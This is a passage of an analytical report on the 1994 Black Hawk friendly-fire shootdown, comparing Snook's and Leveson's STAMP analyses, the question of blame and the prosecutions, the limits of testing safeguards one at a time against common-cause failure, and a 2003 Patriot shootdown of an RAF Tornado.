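Snook and Leveson agree on most of the facts, partly because Leveson took many of them from Snook's book, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Snook better explains why capable people found their own behaviour normal, because he looks closely at what the pilots expected and how the AWACS crew worked together. Leveson is better on decisions by people far from the aircraft, such as Pilkington's reliance on the F-16 briefings.

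Snook and Leveson disagree about why the AWACS controllers never corrected the helicopters' wrong Mode I code. Snook cites testimony from the senior director's court-martial that crews tried to say as little as possible on the radio, that they thought the Black Hawk pilots should know what they were doing, and that pilots did not like being told what to do. Leveson thinks these were probably excuses the controllers found afterwards. The code had been wrong for months, so someone could have raised it on the ground without using the radio. She is right that radio discipline cannot explain months of silence, though it may explain why a controller did not speak up on a particular flight.

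Their remedies also differ, as the changes after the shootdown show. Black Hawk crews in flight had to contact the AWACS at least every twenty minutes and, if they could not, climb until they could. AWACS crews had to broadcast the helicopters' positions periodically to all aircraft. For Leveson, such rules supply the missing feedback and instructions.

Snook's theory suggests that crews might not follow these rules for long. On a quiet day, a call every twenty minutes can seem pointless, and climbing out of a valley exposes a helicopter to the radars it is hiding from. Leveson's method is more useful for deciding which checks an operation needs, and Snook's for predicting which of them people will stop making. A commander could use both by adding the necessary rules and checking months later whether anyone still followed them.

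### Other analyses of the same accident

Several researchers have used the shootdown to try out methods of accident analysis. Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, compared STAMP with three others on eleven criteria:

- AcciMap is a diagram that arranges causes by level, from government and society down to the immediate events.
- HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) sorts errors and the conditions behind them into standard categories.
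- EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) describes how tasks, communication and knowledge are distributed across a team.

They concluded that EAST appeared to perform best. That is plausible, because so many people involved in the accident failed to pass on what they knew. But Stanton was one of EAST's developers, and the comparison depended on judgement, so the result is weak evidence that STAMP is the worse method.

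Ladkin and Stuphorn's *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* uses Why-Because Analysis, which links two events only if the second would not have happened without the first. It starts from the executive summary of the accident board's report. The choice of source matters because the board's report omits the testimony that the helicopter crews stayed on the en route frequency as a safety measure, and an analyst with only that report could easily blame them for it. Leveson's method gave her a reason to look for a decision like this, but she learned of it from Piper.

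Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, recommended approaches based on systems theory, which STAMP is also based on. He argued that a traditional chain-of-events analysis would have focused on the pilots and the AWACS crew. He summarised Leveson's analysis and repeated the 2002 paper's confusion between IFF modes, so his review is not an independent check on her findings.

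Qureshi also overstates the contrast with traditional methods. The US defense secretary, William Perry, reduced the accident board's findings to four causes. Three were the pilots' misidentification, the AWACS crew's failure to intervene and the failure of the IFF. The fourth, an organisational cause, was that the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations. The conventional inquiry therefore found part of what Leveson found. Her analysis also explains how the integration failed and why the commander did not notice.

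### Could STAMP have found the danger beforehand?

Leveson drew up her list of constraints after the shootdown, and some of them seem to restate what went wrong as a rule, which is easy to do in hindsight. For example, one requires the AWACS crew to alert aircraft to any coalition flight missing from the flowsheet, which this crew did not do.

A defender of STAMP can reply that the basic constraint needed no hindsight, because everyone knew that fighter pilots had to know where friendly aircraft were. An analyst in March 1994 could have started from that constraint, asked who told the F-15 pilots about helicopters, and soon found that nobody did. Leveson also describes what people at each level knew and were trying to do, which makes it harder to judge them by what came out later. This reply is convincing for the missing helicopter times, but less convincing for a detail like the second version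 of the Air Tasking Order, which went unnoticed for at least two years.

The results also depend on the analyst, a fault Leveson finds in event chains, because STAMP leaves many choices open too. Her 2002 paper groups the airborne command element with the AWACS controllers, while *Engineering a Safer World* puts the command element and the mission director on a separate level. The paper mentions the refusal to provide an F-15 pilot for the task force's staff, but the book's longer chapter does not. The book also states that coordination problems did not occur at the pilots' level because each aircraft had only one controller. The misunderstanding over "Tally two" was a coordination problem between two pilots in the ordinary sense, but Leveson classifies it as poor feedback.

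These differences do not affect her main conclusions, but analyses by separate teams might differ more than Leveson's own did. Ladkin (2005), in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, addressed this problem in Why-Because Analysis, which is supposed to lead groups that agree on the facts to much the same causal conclusions. He looked for ways to simplify the groups' diagrams so that researchers could compare them directly. A similar test of STAMP would give several teams the same accident file and compare the constraints and control flaws they identified.

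Leveson found that this one accident involved nearly every type of flaw in her classification, and she adds that most accidents involve many. The classification is therefore a good safeguard against ending an investigation too early. She rightly rejects the search for a single root cause, but a commander who cannot correct everything at once still needs to know which flaws are most dangerous, and the classification is a poor guide to what to fix first.

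Leveson's analysis explained the shootdown eight years after it happened, so it could not show that STAMP predicts accidents. She has developed a related method for finding hazards in advance, and she writes that her techniques have worked well on real systems and cost less than existing ones. That is encouraging, but it is her own assessment. In 2012 Blane and colleagues still left it to future research to determine which methods could both explain accidents and predict how well a system would withstand them. A fair test would apply STAMP and a rival method to the same working systems, record the hazards each identified, and compare them with the incidents that followed.

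## Were individuals to blame, or the system?

Leveson and colleagues wrote that the goal of their model was "not to determine blame". But the Air Force had to decide whether to prosecute anyone, and many of the victims' relatives thought it decided badly. The dispute is mostly about how to judge the two pilots. They broke a rule meant to prevent hasty attacks, but the operation's staff had never told them about the helicopters.

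### The case against the pilots

Wickson did not report the intercept to the airborne command element, although the Airspace Control Order required him to. The airborne command element would have told the mission director on the ground, who would have told the air component's director of operations, so Wickson bypassed all three officers. Officials told GAO that the order was designed to slow an engagement down so that staff had time to check. The order also stated that direction from the airborne command element or the mission director was final.

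The order's wording gave the pilots a partial defence. Its first volume told crews to report anything unusual to the airborne command element or the AWACS, and Wickson told the AWACS about his contact twice. But the second volume made the AWACS crew a fallback for when the command element was unavailable, and the accident board had evidence that the pilots had read both volumes.

They had also had a recent reminder on about 7 April, when a different officer serving as airborne command element overheard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi fighter. He had worked out that the Iraqi aircraft was outside the no-fly zone, and he suspected it was luring the F-15s towards other aircraft. He told the pilots several times to stop but got no response. They turned back only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base.

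That evening several F-15 pilots, including the ones he had called off, asked him whether he was a "combat player" and whether officers in his post were too conservative. At the next meeting of detachment commanders, the director of operations told the F-15 representative that the airborne command element's decisions were final. GAO could not confirm that May, who commanded the F-15 detachment, was at the meeting, but officials said the incident and the instruction were well known among the fighter pilots.

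General Pilkington, the task force commander, thought the rivalry with F-16 pilots also explained why Wickson and May had not reported, since involving the chain of command would have slowed things down and ruined their chance of a shootdown. Other officials agreed that this rivalry had become more intense than usual, but its link to these two pilots is Pilkington's opinion. He was not a neutral witness, because he flew F-16s himself and had been under investigation.

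The case against the pilots does not depend on that motive. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone and threatened nobody, and the pilots had time to ask questions and a standing order to do so. The operations officer of the F-15 squadron, who had no obvious reason to be hard on F-15 pilots, told GAO that the two had acted too hastily and should have asked more questions. The board's senior legal adviser thought they had been unnecessarily aggressive.

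### The families and the Senate investigator

Some of the relatives went further. Joan Piper, in *A chain of events* (2000), told the story of her daughter Laura, a 25-year-old Air Force intelligence officer who died in the shootdown, and the book's subtitle calls the aftermath a "government cover-up". (The text of the 2002 paper by Leveson and colleagues mistakenly names the author as Laura Piper and describes the daughter as an Army officer. Its reference list has the right author.)

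Almost seven years after the shootdown, Piper told the CBS correspondent Byron Pitts in *'A Great Deal Of Arrogance'*, "I refuse to call it an accident." Pitts reported her claim that nobody was ever held responsible and that the military did everything in its power to hide the truth. Her husband, a retired Air Force colonel, agreed that the military had been dishonest. Eric Thorson, the chief investigator of a Senate inquiry, agreed at least about the lack of accountability. He said that officers had refused to appear when the Senate subpoenaed them: "Basically they told the United States Senate to go to hell." Larry Wortzel, a retired Army colonel, disagreed, telling Pitts that the military could investigate and punish its own.

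Piper's claims about accountability and a cover-up need different evidence. The accountability claim depends on what happened to the officers. The cover-up claim is harder to dismiss for the disciplinary process, which outsiders could not examine properly, than for the accident board, which published its finding that Wickson had misidentified the helicopters and that May had been unable to identify them but had failed to tell Wickson.

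### The case against the system

The board president's "chain of events" includes both system failures and individual ones, though it is often cited in favour of the system view. It starts with unclear guidance from the task force and ends with the two pilots' mistakes.

The figure of more than 130 mistakes is weaker support than it looks. It comes from one official who took part in the disciplinary investigations, not from an official count. It also depends on how mistakes are counted, since four officers aboard the AWACS failing to speak up could be one mistake or four. Still, the number makes it hard to believe that two people caused the shootdown by themselves.

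The better argument is that a different AWACS crew, with the same schedule and the same habits, probably would not have done much better, since earlier crews had neglected the helicopters too. The publisher of Snook's book writes that after almost two years of investigation "no culprit emerged, no bad guy showed himself, no smoking gun was found". Leveson and colleagues accept that the pilots and the AWACS crew made mistakes, but argue that these seem to explain the whole accident only if you look at just its last few minutes.

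The argument that replacements would have made the same mistake is less convincing for the pilots. Other fighter pilots had flown in the same badly coordinated operation for three years without shooting down a helicopter. But the indiscipline that counts against Wickson and May also counts against their superiors. The air component had already held a safety meeting about flight discipline, and its assistant director of operations told GAO that there was very little oversight of the F-15s. Commanders who know that a group of pilots resists instructions are responsible for doing something effective about it. Their failure to do so adds to their own blame, though it doesn't obviously reduce the pilots'.

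After more than 30,000 hours of work, the Air Force's own task force concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger Air Force problem, and it named the two breakdowns in crew performance. Yet it also recommended that every AWACS crew in the Air Force retrain and recertify, and that crews spend less time deployed away from home. These measures could have been precautions, but they are odd remedies if the fault lay with one crew. Even if the rest of the Air Force was sound, the people who ran this operation could still have been at fault.

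### Prosecutions and sanctions

The military investigated 14 officers through two commands. Air Combat Command handled the seven connected with the AWACS. Its inquiry team gathered new testimony, flew in an AWACS and watched simulated missions. US Air Forces in Europe handled the two pilots and five of the operation's senior officers. Its inquiry officer, who was the pilots' own wing commander, relied on the interviews the accident board had already done.

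The first inquiry led to charges of dereliction of duty against five officers, but only the senior director, Captain Wang, stood trial. The Virginian-Pilot's *Captain Faces Court-Martial in Iraq Friendly-Fire Incident* (1994) reported that he said he had followed his training and used the equipment the Air Force gave him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* reported his lawyer's argument that he was a scapegoat for a failure of the whole control system. In June 1995 a military jury acquitted him after five hours, which Ruane (1995), in *Officer Cleared In 'Friendly-Fire' Shootdown*, called a "swift and stunning verdict". Leveson and colleagues wrongly say he was tried for negligent homicide.

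May faced 26 counts of negligent homicide, as well as dereliction charges. The commander of the 17th Air Force dismissed the charges on the investigating officer's recommendation. The Moscow Times' *Dismissal In Friendly Fire Case* noted that this ended the possibility of criminal action against any of the Air Force personnel based in Europe.

Nobody charged Wickson, who testified against May under a grant of immunity. The immunity covered only his testimony, so prosecutors could still have used other evidence against him, though press accounts sometimes make it sound complete. Time magazine pointed out that nobody called Pilkington to testify in May's case, although he later said at Wang's court-martial that the F-15 pilots had violated the rules of engagement.

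In all, ten officers received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no adverse action. In August 1995, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, found that several officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. He wrote critical letters for the files of seven officers, including Pilkington, both pilots and Wang. The seven did not include the airborne command element, who had the authority to stop the attack. Fogleman also disqualified the pilots from flying duties for three years and barred three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

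An official U.S. Department of Defense biography of Fogleman calls these letters "career-ending", so it is not literally true that nobody was held responsible. (The biography also says that all seven officers had escaped prosecution, but Wang was prosecuted.) Fogleman acted six days after a congressional hearing on the case. The Air Force's top lawyer, General Nolan Sklute, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that concern for the families had not driven the decision, and added, "We're not talking about criminals."

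### What the investigators left out or could not see

The accident board knew about the pilots' duty to report but did not mention it in its report. Its legal adviser told GAO that the breach had not seemed significant because the airborne command element knew about the intercept anyway. The board also thought that the operation's management had let standards slip so far that command failures deserved most of the attention. The board's focus on the system therefore helped keep a relevant breach by individuals out of the report. This is a danger of systemic explanations, although Leveson's includes the breach.

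The board then made the omission worse by repeating the mistaken claim that the airborne command element had no authority. The claim came from the former air component commander, who had left his post several days before the shootdown. His successor and the director of operations, who had delegated the authority himself, both testified otherwise, but the board left their testimony out. Readers of the report would not have learned that the pilots had bypassed a safeguard, or that the officer responsible for it could have acted.

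GAO found that the board had also not discussed F-15 discipline or the pilots' haste, and did not know about the spoken instruction from the week before. GAO thought a fuller report could have influenced the disciplinary decisions, though it would not have changed the board president's conclusion about the chain of events. The gaps probably mattered most in the pilots' case, where the inquiry officer collected no evidence of his own.

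GAO found no evidence that superiors had improperly influenced the military justice process, but it could not rule this out. The Defense Department refused to let it interview the generals who decided on charges or the officers who investigated the charges, arguing that this would endanger the independence of military justice. GAO had promised to ask only about improper influence from above.

The available evidence was uneven. In Wang's case, six officials stated in writing that nobody had improperly influenced them or that they had not tried to influence others. The three officials in the European investigations, which included the pilots' case, gave no similar statements. That leaves less assurance that the decisions that most angered the families were free of improper influence, though the missing statements are not evidence of a cover-up.

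### Would obeying the reporting rule have saved the helicopters?

GAO wrote that it is difficult to predict whether direct contact with the airborne command element would have changed the outcome. The answer depends a lot on whether Wickson would have waited for a reply.

If he had reported the contact and carried on, his report would have given the officer almost no new information, and the board was right to that extent. The officer could already hear the radio, could not read his radar display and presumed that the Black Hawks had landed.

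Suppose instead that Wickson had asked for guidance and held off. The officer said that a question like that usually led him and the AWACS crew to find out whose aircraft it was. The en route controller had spoken to the helicopter pilots, the helicopters' transponder replies were on the screens, and the communications centre at Incirlik had a schedule that included Irbil. Any of these could have been enough to identify the helicopters. Even if the search had found nothing, the officer might have stopped the attack because he was worried about an Iraqi trap. A colleague had stopped another attack partly for that reason a week earlier.

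He might still have approved the attack. Wickson sounded sure that he had seen Hinds, and the AWACS crew had already failed to connect his contact with the Black Hawks. But the fighters had time to wait, so a long search would have done them no harm. Asking and then waiting would probably have saved the helicopters.

Other people could have broken the chain too. Nobody can rerun the morning, but the evidence supports some rough estimates:

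| If this had happened | Would the helicopters have survived? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wickson reported the intercept but did not wait | Doubtful | The airborne command element already knew of it |
| Wickson asked for guidance and waited | Probably | Several people had information that could identify the helicopters |
| May said that he could not identify them | Possibly | Wickson may already have announced the attack |
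| An AWACS controller mentioned Black Hawks in the zone | Very probably | The pilots would have had a friendly explanation for the contact |
| The F-15 pilots' papers listed the flight to Irbil | Very probably | They would have expected helicopters there |

More than one of these changes would probably have been enough on its own to prevent the shootdown, so asking who could have prevented it identifies several people rather than a single culprit.

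### Causing a death and being to blame for it

Blame requires more than a causal contribution. A person must also have had a duty, been able to carry it out, and failed without a good excuse. The Black Hawk pilots contributed to the shootdown by flying low through a valley where the AWACS lost track of them, but they had a good reason to fly there and nobody sensibly blames them. Failing to report, by contrast, was a breach of duty even if a report would have achieved nothing.

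The system's failures give the pilots a good excuse for believing that no friendly aircraft were in the zone, since almost everyone had told them so. They are a much poorer excuse for not reporting, because the reporting rule was meant for cases when pilots did not know whose aircraft they had found. Wickson's duty to report also began before he thought he had recognised a Hind. So one can accept nearly all of Snook's and Leveson's explanation and still hold that the pilots were at fault for their haste.

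Even if the system explains the shootdown, individuals can still be to blame. Officers decided what went into the schedule and did not fix the poor coordination between Army and Air Force planners. Their share of the blame is harder to judge because each was further from the deaths and knew less about what the others were doing. But it would be unfair to excuse senior officers because the fault was "systemic" and then put a captain on trial for working within the system they ran.

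The legal process dealt badly with faults that depended on each other. The inquiry officer in the AWACS case advised against charges of negligent homicide on the grounds that the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". That description is hard to accept, since the controllers' job included warning pilots about friendly aircraft precisely because pilots can misidentify them. In May's case, the investigating officer reasoned that Wickson had relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters, although May fired a missile of his own. Wickson never faced charges. Each decision had its reasons, but as a result no court ever ruled on whether the attack itself was negligent.

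## Would testing each part have revealed the danger?

The operation had several safeguards against this mistake, and several people could have saved the helicopters. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote, in a letter that GAO quotes, that the safeguards were "supposed to ensure an accident of this nature could never happen". If someone had tested each safeguard separately in March 1994, the results would probably have encouraged the same belief. Nearly all the equipment passed its tests even after the shootdown. The greater danger was that the safeguards could all fail on the same morning for related reasons.

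### What a test of one part leaves out

A component test checks one part against its specification. Such a test could confirm that the F-15's radio resisted jamming, as required, but not whether a Black Hawk crew would hear its transmissions. That required a test with both aircraft's radios.

The same is true of people. Suppose an instructor had shown May pictures of aircraft and he had got one in ten wrong. That score would measure how often he made mistakes when he had to answer for himself, but on 14 April he answered after his leader had called two Hinds. For any two safeguards, A and B:

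P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Testing two parts separately measures how often each one misses an error. Multiplying those two rates to estimate how often both miss, when the misses are not independent, is the mistake that Snook called the fallacy of social redundancy. If May nearly always accepted what Wickson told him, the probability that May would miss an error Wickson had already missed is close to 1, however well May scores when tested alone.

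Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argues that testers usually evaluate safety as they evaluate performance, by isolating components and measuring how reliable each one is. He also points out that testing is when a design is first used in real operation. Montes was a US Air Force major with flight-test training, so he knew the practice firsthand. But Leveson supervised his thesis, and STPA is her method for finding hazards in advance, so his argument is not independent support for her view.

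Units came to northern Iraq on temporary duty after training at their home bases, so much of their first work together took place in live operations. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that F-15 pilots changed every six to eight weeks and AWACS crews changed even more often. Even a thorough test of the whole operation in January would have involved different people from those who flew in April.

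### Five safeguards that fail together

In this invented example, five safeguards protect friendly helicopters, and fighters attack only if all five fail. On most missions, each safeguard fails one time in ten, independently of the others. On 2 per cent of missions, a shared condition weakens all five, and each fails half the time.

| | Ordinary missions | Missions with the shared condition | All missions |
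|---|---|---|---|
| Share of missions | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| Each safeguard misses | 10% | 50% | 10.8% |
| All five miss | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 | About 6.3 in 10,000 |

A tester who examines each safeguard separately, over a fair sample of missions, finds that each one misses 10.8 per cent of the time. Multiplying the five rates gives a chance of about 1.5 in 100,000 that all five miss on the same mission, but the true rate is about 43 times higher. The test results are correct, but multiplying them is a mistake because more than 98 per cent of the attacks happen on the 2 per cent of missions with the shared condition.

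The tester cannot estimate even roughly how safe the combination is without knowing how the misses are related. If separate tests show that five safeguards each miss 10.8 per cent of the time, all five might miss together on 10.8 per cent of missions, or they might never all miss together.

Separate tests can also lead engineers to work on the wrong problem. Suppose they halve every safeguard's miss rate on ordinary missions, from 10 to 5 per cent. The product of the separate results improves about twentyfold, but the true rate of attacks falls by less than 2 per cent. Removing the shared condition would make attacks about 63 times rarer, even if no safeguard performed better on ordinary missions.

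In the real operation, the closest thing to this shared condition was the helicopters' absence from the schedule. Because of it, both pilots expected no friendly aircraft when they looked at the helicopters. The airborne command element presumed that the Black Hawks had landed. The AWACS controllers assumed the same, and had no published route to Irbil that might have made them doubt it. The IFF did not depend on the schedule, which is one reason its unexplained failure matters so much. But the wrong Mode I code came from the same poor coordination between the Army and the Air Force.

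The invented example doesn't match the shootdown exactly. The helicopters' times were missing every day, so the rare condition was the presence of helicopters deep in the zone while fighters were searching it. The example also optimistically assumes that the five safeguards fail independently once the shared condition holds, whereas May's check depended on Wickson's as well as on the schedule.

The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared combat identification to a layered defence, in which more layers mean less friendly fire. This works if the layers fail for different reasons. Another briefing based on the same schedule would have been an extra layer that added hardly any protection.

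Engineers have long known this problem as common-cause failure, and a good engineer would check what the safeguards had in common before multiplying the five figures. But an engineer can allow only for a shared cause that somebody has thought of. In this case, somebody would have had to notice that several apparently separate assurances came from the same schedule, which did not include helicopter times.

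### What 50,000 safe hours could show

Commanders also had the operation's record of 50,000 hours without an accident, which tested all the parts together in real conditions. If the chance of an accident in any hour is p, the chance of 50,000 hours without one is (1 − p)^50,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 6 in 100,000. The upper limit on the average accident rate was therefore about one in 17,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence.

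That rate is an average over all 50,000 hours, and most of those hours involved no meeting between a fighter and an unlisted helicopter, so they did not test what would happen at one. If, hypothetically, the dangerous configuration of helicopters deep in the zone during a fighter sweep had occurred only 20 times before 14 April, the same reasoning would use 20 trials instead of 50,000. With q as the chance of disaster each time, (1 − q)^20 falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.14, so the record would have been compatible with a chance of disaster of about 14 per cent on each occasion.

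Twenty occasions in about 1,000 days is 2 per cent, the same rate as in the invented example, where each such mission carried a 1 in 32 risk of an attack. At that risk, the operation would have had about a 53 per cent chance of getting through all 20 without an attack.

These calculations assume that every occasion was equally risky, which is unlikely because crews and habits changed. They show how little the total hours could prove, but they don't estimate the actual risk. The helicopter pilots' complaints about radar locks in October 1993 were more useful evidence. Staff could have counted the locks and asked each fighter pilot how he had learned that the helicopter was friendly. If the pilots were usually told by someone who happened to know, the operation was relying on luck to identify friendly helicopters.

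### The crew's simulator session

The rules required the AWACS crew to practise together in two three-hour simulator sessions before leaving Oklahoma, but the second was cancelled because of a wing exercise. The mission crew commander, the airborne command element and the air surveillance officer all missed the first. A different air surveillance officer, who was already in Turkey, then replaced the one assigned to the crew.

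The computer tape that Boeing supplied had old maps, left out the Black Hawks, and listed no Mode I codes. *Engineering a Safer World* adds that the tape's rules of engagement were outdated and much more restrictive than the real ones.

Each omission removed a chance to discover something that mattered on 14 April. The session included no Black Hawks, so nobody had to decide which controller was responsible for them. It also left out Mode I codes, so nobody could notice an aircraft using the wrong one. The officer who would later put an arrow on the senior director's screen was absent, so he could not practise answering her queries. If the stricter rules made the simulated fighters slower to fire, the session gave the crew a false idea of how much time they would have to intervene.

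The crew might have worked better as a team if everyone had attended both sessions, which matters for Snook's explanation. But the tape left out the Eagle Flight helicopters, so even with full attendance, an instructor could have marked every controller as competent without learning what the crew would do about them.

### A joint exercise that could have exposed the problem

The US military already had evidence that joint tests could produce alarming results. In the early 1990s it tested whether fighters and surface-to-air missiles such as the Patriot could operate in the same airspace, and friendly-fire levels exceeded 30 per cent in some cases. The Defense Science Board thought these levels showed what happens when forces try a complex arrangement without practising and refining it, and did not consider them realistic rates. The tests helped lead to a regular joint exercise, first held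 in September 1995, nearly 17 months after the shootdown.

Stone's *All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team* describes that exercise on the Mississippi coast, which included an AWACS, F-15s, Black Hawks and real Hinds on the opposing side. The organisers first linked the command crews and fighter crews in a simulation, partly to check the scenario. They wanted data on how the services' systems worked together and did not grade the operators. Stone had worked for the organisers and wrote before the results were ready. In his account, the F-15s fought mainly over the Gulf of Mexico while the helicopters worked inland, so even this exercise would not necessarily have put a Black Hawk in an F-15's path.

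A much smaller exercise would have been enough for northern Iraq, using aircraft that the operation already had:

1. On the ground, an F-15 pilot tries to call a Black Hawk crew by radio. Each crew sets its IFF codes from its own copy of the Air Tasking Order, and technicians check that the fighter displays a friendly reply.
2. A newly arrived AWACS crew works through a helicopter flight from Zakhu to Irbil in a simulator, using the real schedule and the helicopter pilots' real code words. Observers ask each controller where the helicopters are and who is responsible for them.
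3. Two Black Hawks with external fuel tanks fly through mountains in Turkey while two unarmed F-15s search the area. Nobody gives the fighter pilots any information that they would not normally receive. Each pilot records what he thinks the helicopters are before he hears the other's answer.
4. On some flights, Hinds take the Black Hawks' place. The coalition could perhaps have borrowed them from Turkey.
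5. The crews repeat the flights with the helicopters' times in the schedule.

The Hinds are necessary because an exercise with only friendly helicopters would reward pilots for refusing to shoot at anything. The Defense Science Board makes the wider point that the rules with the least friendly fire are usually not those with the fewest casualties, since an unstopped enemy can also kill people.

The first two steps would probably have revealed the most. The radio call would have failed on the first attempt, and the two versions of the Air Tasking Order would have given two different Mode I codes. An observer who asked the en route controller where "Lima" was would have learned that he did not know. Finding these problems did not require an unlucky combination of events.

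The flights need more repetition, but far less if testers deliberately create the shared condition. In the invented example, testers who took missions as they came would have to observe about 4,700 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing all five safeguards miss together. If they created the condition, about 95 missions would be enough. They could learn even faster by recording each safeguard's result instead of waiting for a simulated attack. In ten flights under the shared condition, a safeguard that misses half the time has about a 95 per cent chance of missing at least three times, compared with 7 per cent for one that misses a tenth of the time.

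Joint exercises can also reveal inconsistencies between parts that each seem to work. Small and Gresback's *Team evaluates combat identification* describes a later exercise, with nearly 2,000 participants, that dealt with systems reporting different coordinates for the same target. In its example, a radar aircraft and a drone identify the same target but report positions a kilometre apart, and someone using only one of the systems would not see the discrepancy.

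The accident board's filmed re-enactments of the visual passes are the best evidence that a flight test could have revealed the danger. The board had only six weeks for its whole investigation, and someone could have filmed the same approaches a year earlier. But the re-enactments did not explain the Mode IV result, so a joint exercise might well have missed that problem.

People who know they are in an exercise tend to follow the rules, so F-15 pilots might have reported to the airborne command element during the test but not afterwards. Testers would also have struggled to reproduce the attraction of a rare chance at combat. A clean result would have proved little, because in the invented example a single mission with the shared condition still has a 97 per cent chance of ending safely.

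The most serious limit is that somebody would have had to think of including the helicopters. An organiser who built the scenario from the fighters' flowsheet would have left them out, as the simulator tape did. It would have been safer to start from a list of everything that flew in the zone, including flights the air component did not plan.

### What commanders changed afterwards

The corrective measures are evidence of where the defects were. Commanders introduced the first on 15 April 1994, the day after the shootdown and long before the accident board reported. The measures in the table come from GAO and *Engineering a Safer World*.

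| Change | Defect it addressed | Could a test of one part have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter times in the Air Tasking Order, which the crews then had to keep to | Helicopter plans did not reach the fighter pilots | No; the order was complete by its own rules |
| New radios in the Black Hawks | Fighter and helicopter crews could not talk | No; each radio worked |
| Spoken confirmation of a Mode IV check before entry | Nobody had confirmed that each aircraft's reply was readable that day | Only partly; the check needs two aircraft and the day's codes |
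| White stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades | Fighter pilots above could not see the flags | No; the flags were there, as the rules required |
| New aircraft-recognition training | Pilots had not studied Black Hawks with external tanks, or from above | Yes, with the right pictures |
| Retraining and recertification of every AWACS crew | Crews did not know who was responsible for helicopters | Yes, if the test included helicopters |
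| A colonel whose only job was to command the air component | The previous commander had also led two wings | No; this was a fault in the organisation |

Most of these changes concern a connection between two groups or two pieces of equipment. The rotor stripes are an example. The green paint hid the helicopters as intended, and the flags complied with the rule that every aircraft must display its nationality prominently. The problem appeared only when a fighter pilot had to recognise the helicopter from above at high speed.

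The recognition training and the recertification are important exceptions. An examiner could have shown an F-15 pilot a picture of a Black Hawk with fuel tanks, taken from above and behind, and asked what it was. The pilot might well have failed this component test. In January 1996, the Air Force's fighter units received a replacement for the old slides that could show aircraft from many angles, in every configuration and paint scheme. So better tests of individual parts would have revealed some of the danger, if their designers had known what conditions to include.

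Corrective measures show what commanders thought was wrong, and after 26 deaths they had reason to change anything that might have contributed. The AWACS measures went well beyond this operation. All crews had recertified by 13 October 1994, and the number of crews rose from 28 to 40 by August 1996. Their average time away from home fell from 166 to 135 days a year, still above the target of 120. These figures suggest the Air Force saw overwork as a problem, but they do not prove that tiredness affected the crew on 14 April.

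None of the immediate measures repaired a broken part. This fits the view that the main defects were in how the parts worked together, but it does not rule out an IFF fault, since an undetected fault would also have gone unrepaired. After the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered the services to make full use of the Mark XII system, which includes Mode IV, and to monitor its performance. In 1996 the Defense Science Board was still hearing conflicting accounts of how well the system worked in the field, and called for a thorough evaluation in the field and on the bench.

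## Have later shootdowns followed the same pattern?

Later shootdowns have partly followed the same pattern. In 2003 and 2024, American crews shot down friendly aircraft that other people in the same network could probably have identified, much as in 1994. But in both later cases the electronic identification was also faulty, so neither was an accident in which every part worked. The loss of three American fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 may resemble the Black Hawk shootdown more closely, but officials have published no explanation of it.

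### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Nearby, at Camp Doha, a US Army battery was protecting troops with Patriots, guided missiles that can destroy aircraft and other missiles. The second Tornado stayed high until it was close to the base and then dived towards the runway, a normal way to land in a war zone. The Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

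The RAF's board of inquiry named eight contributing factors. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) re-examined the case using Leveson's STAMP model. Leveson supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent test of the model, but its facts come mainly from the inquiry and a 2005 Defense Science Board report.

This case probably did include a component failure. The inquiry found that the battery's Mode IV interrogator had worked throughout, and found no evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission. It concluded that the aircraft's IFF had failed, most likely through a loss of power, and that the cockpit display might not have warned the crew. The Tornado's Mode IV had passed a ground check before the flight.

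The power failure is an inference, though. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode IV had performed poorly in many training exercises and that nobody had properly fixed it, so one missing reply is weak evidence that the transponder had lost power. A failure to reply throughout the mission would be stronger evidence, but McCarthy found no mention of any air traffic controller querying the aircraft. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not report the Tornado or log a fault.

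The rest of the case looks more like 1994. The battery had no data link to its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by voice, through another battery, and that was too slow for the minute or so they had. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

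The crew also had not loaded the codes for Mode I, which all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy counts this as the loss of a second check, but whether it was depends on what had failed in the Tornado. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have replied in Mode I either, and loading the codes would have made no difference.

Two sensible sets of instructions also conflicted. The Tornado crew kept to the published speeds and heights for the approach, but these had been set without regard to where the Patriot batteries were. The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because it had to recognise many types around the world. An aircraft that followed the approach procedure could therefore meet those criteria. This interaction failure happened even though the air and land commands had liaison staff at their headquarters, whereas the equivalent post in the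 northern Iraq operation had been empty.

After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a positive IFF check on every aircraft after take-off. Commanders of the operation over northern Iraq had introduced a similar check nine years earlier.

A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that year, killing its pilot (*A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, New Lines Magazine). McCarthy does not analyse that loss, but the Defense Science Board's criticisms of the Patriot's software, displays and training applied to the whole system.

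### What the crew added to the software's answer

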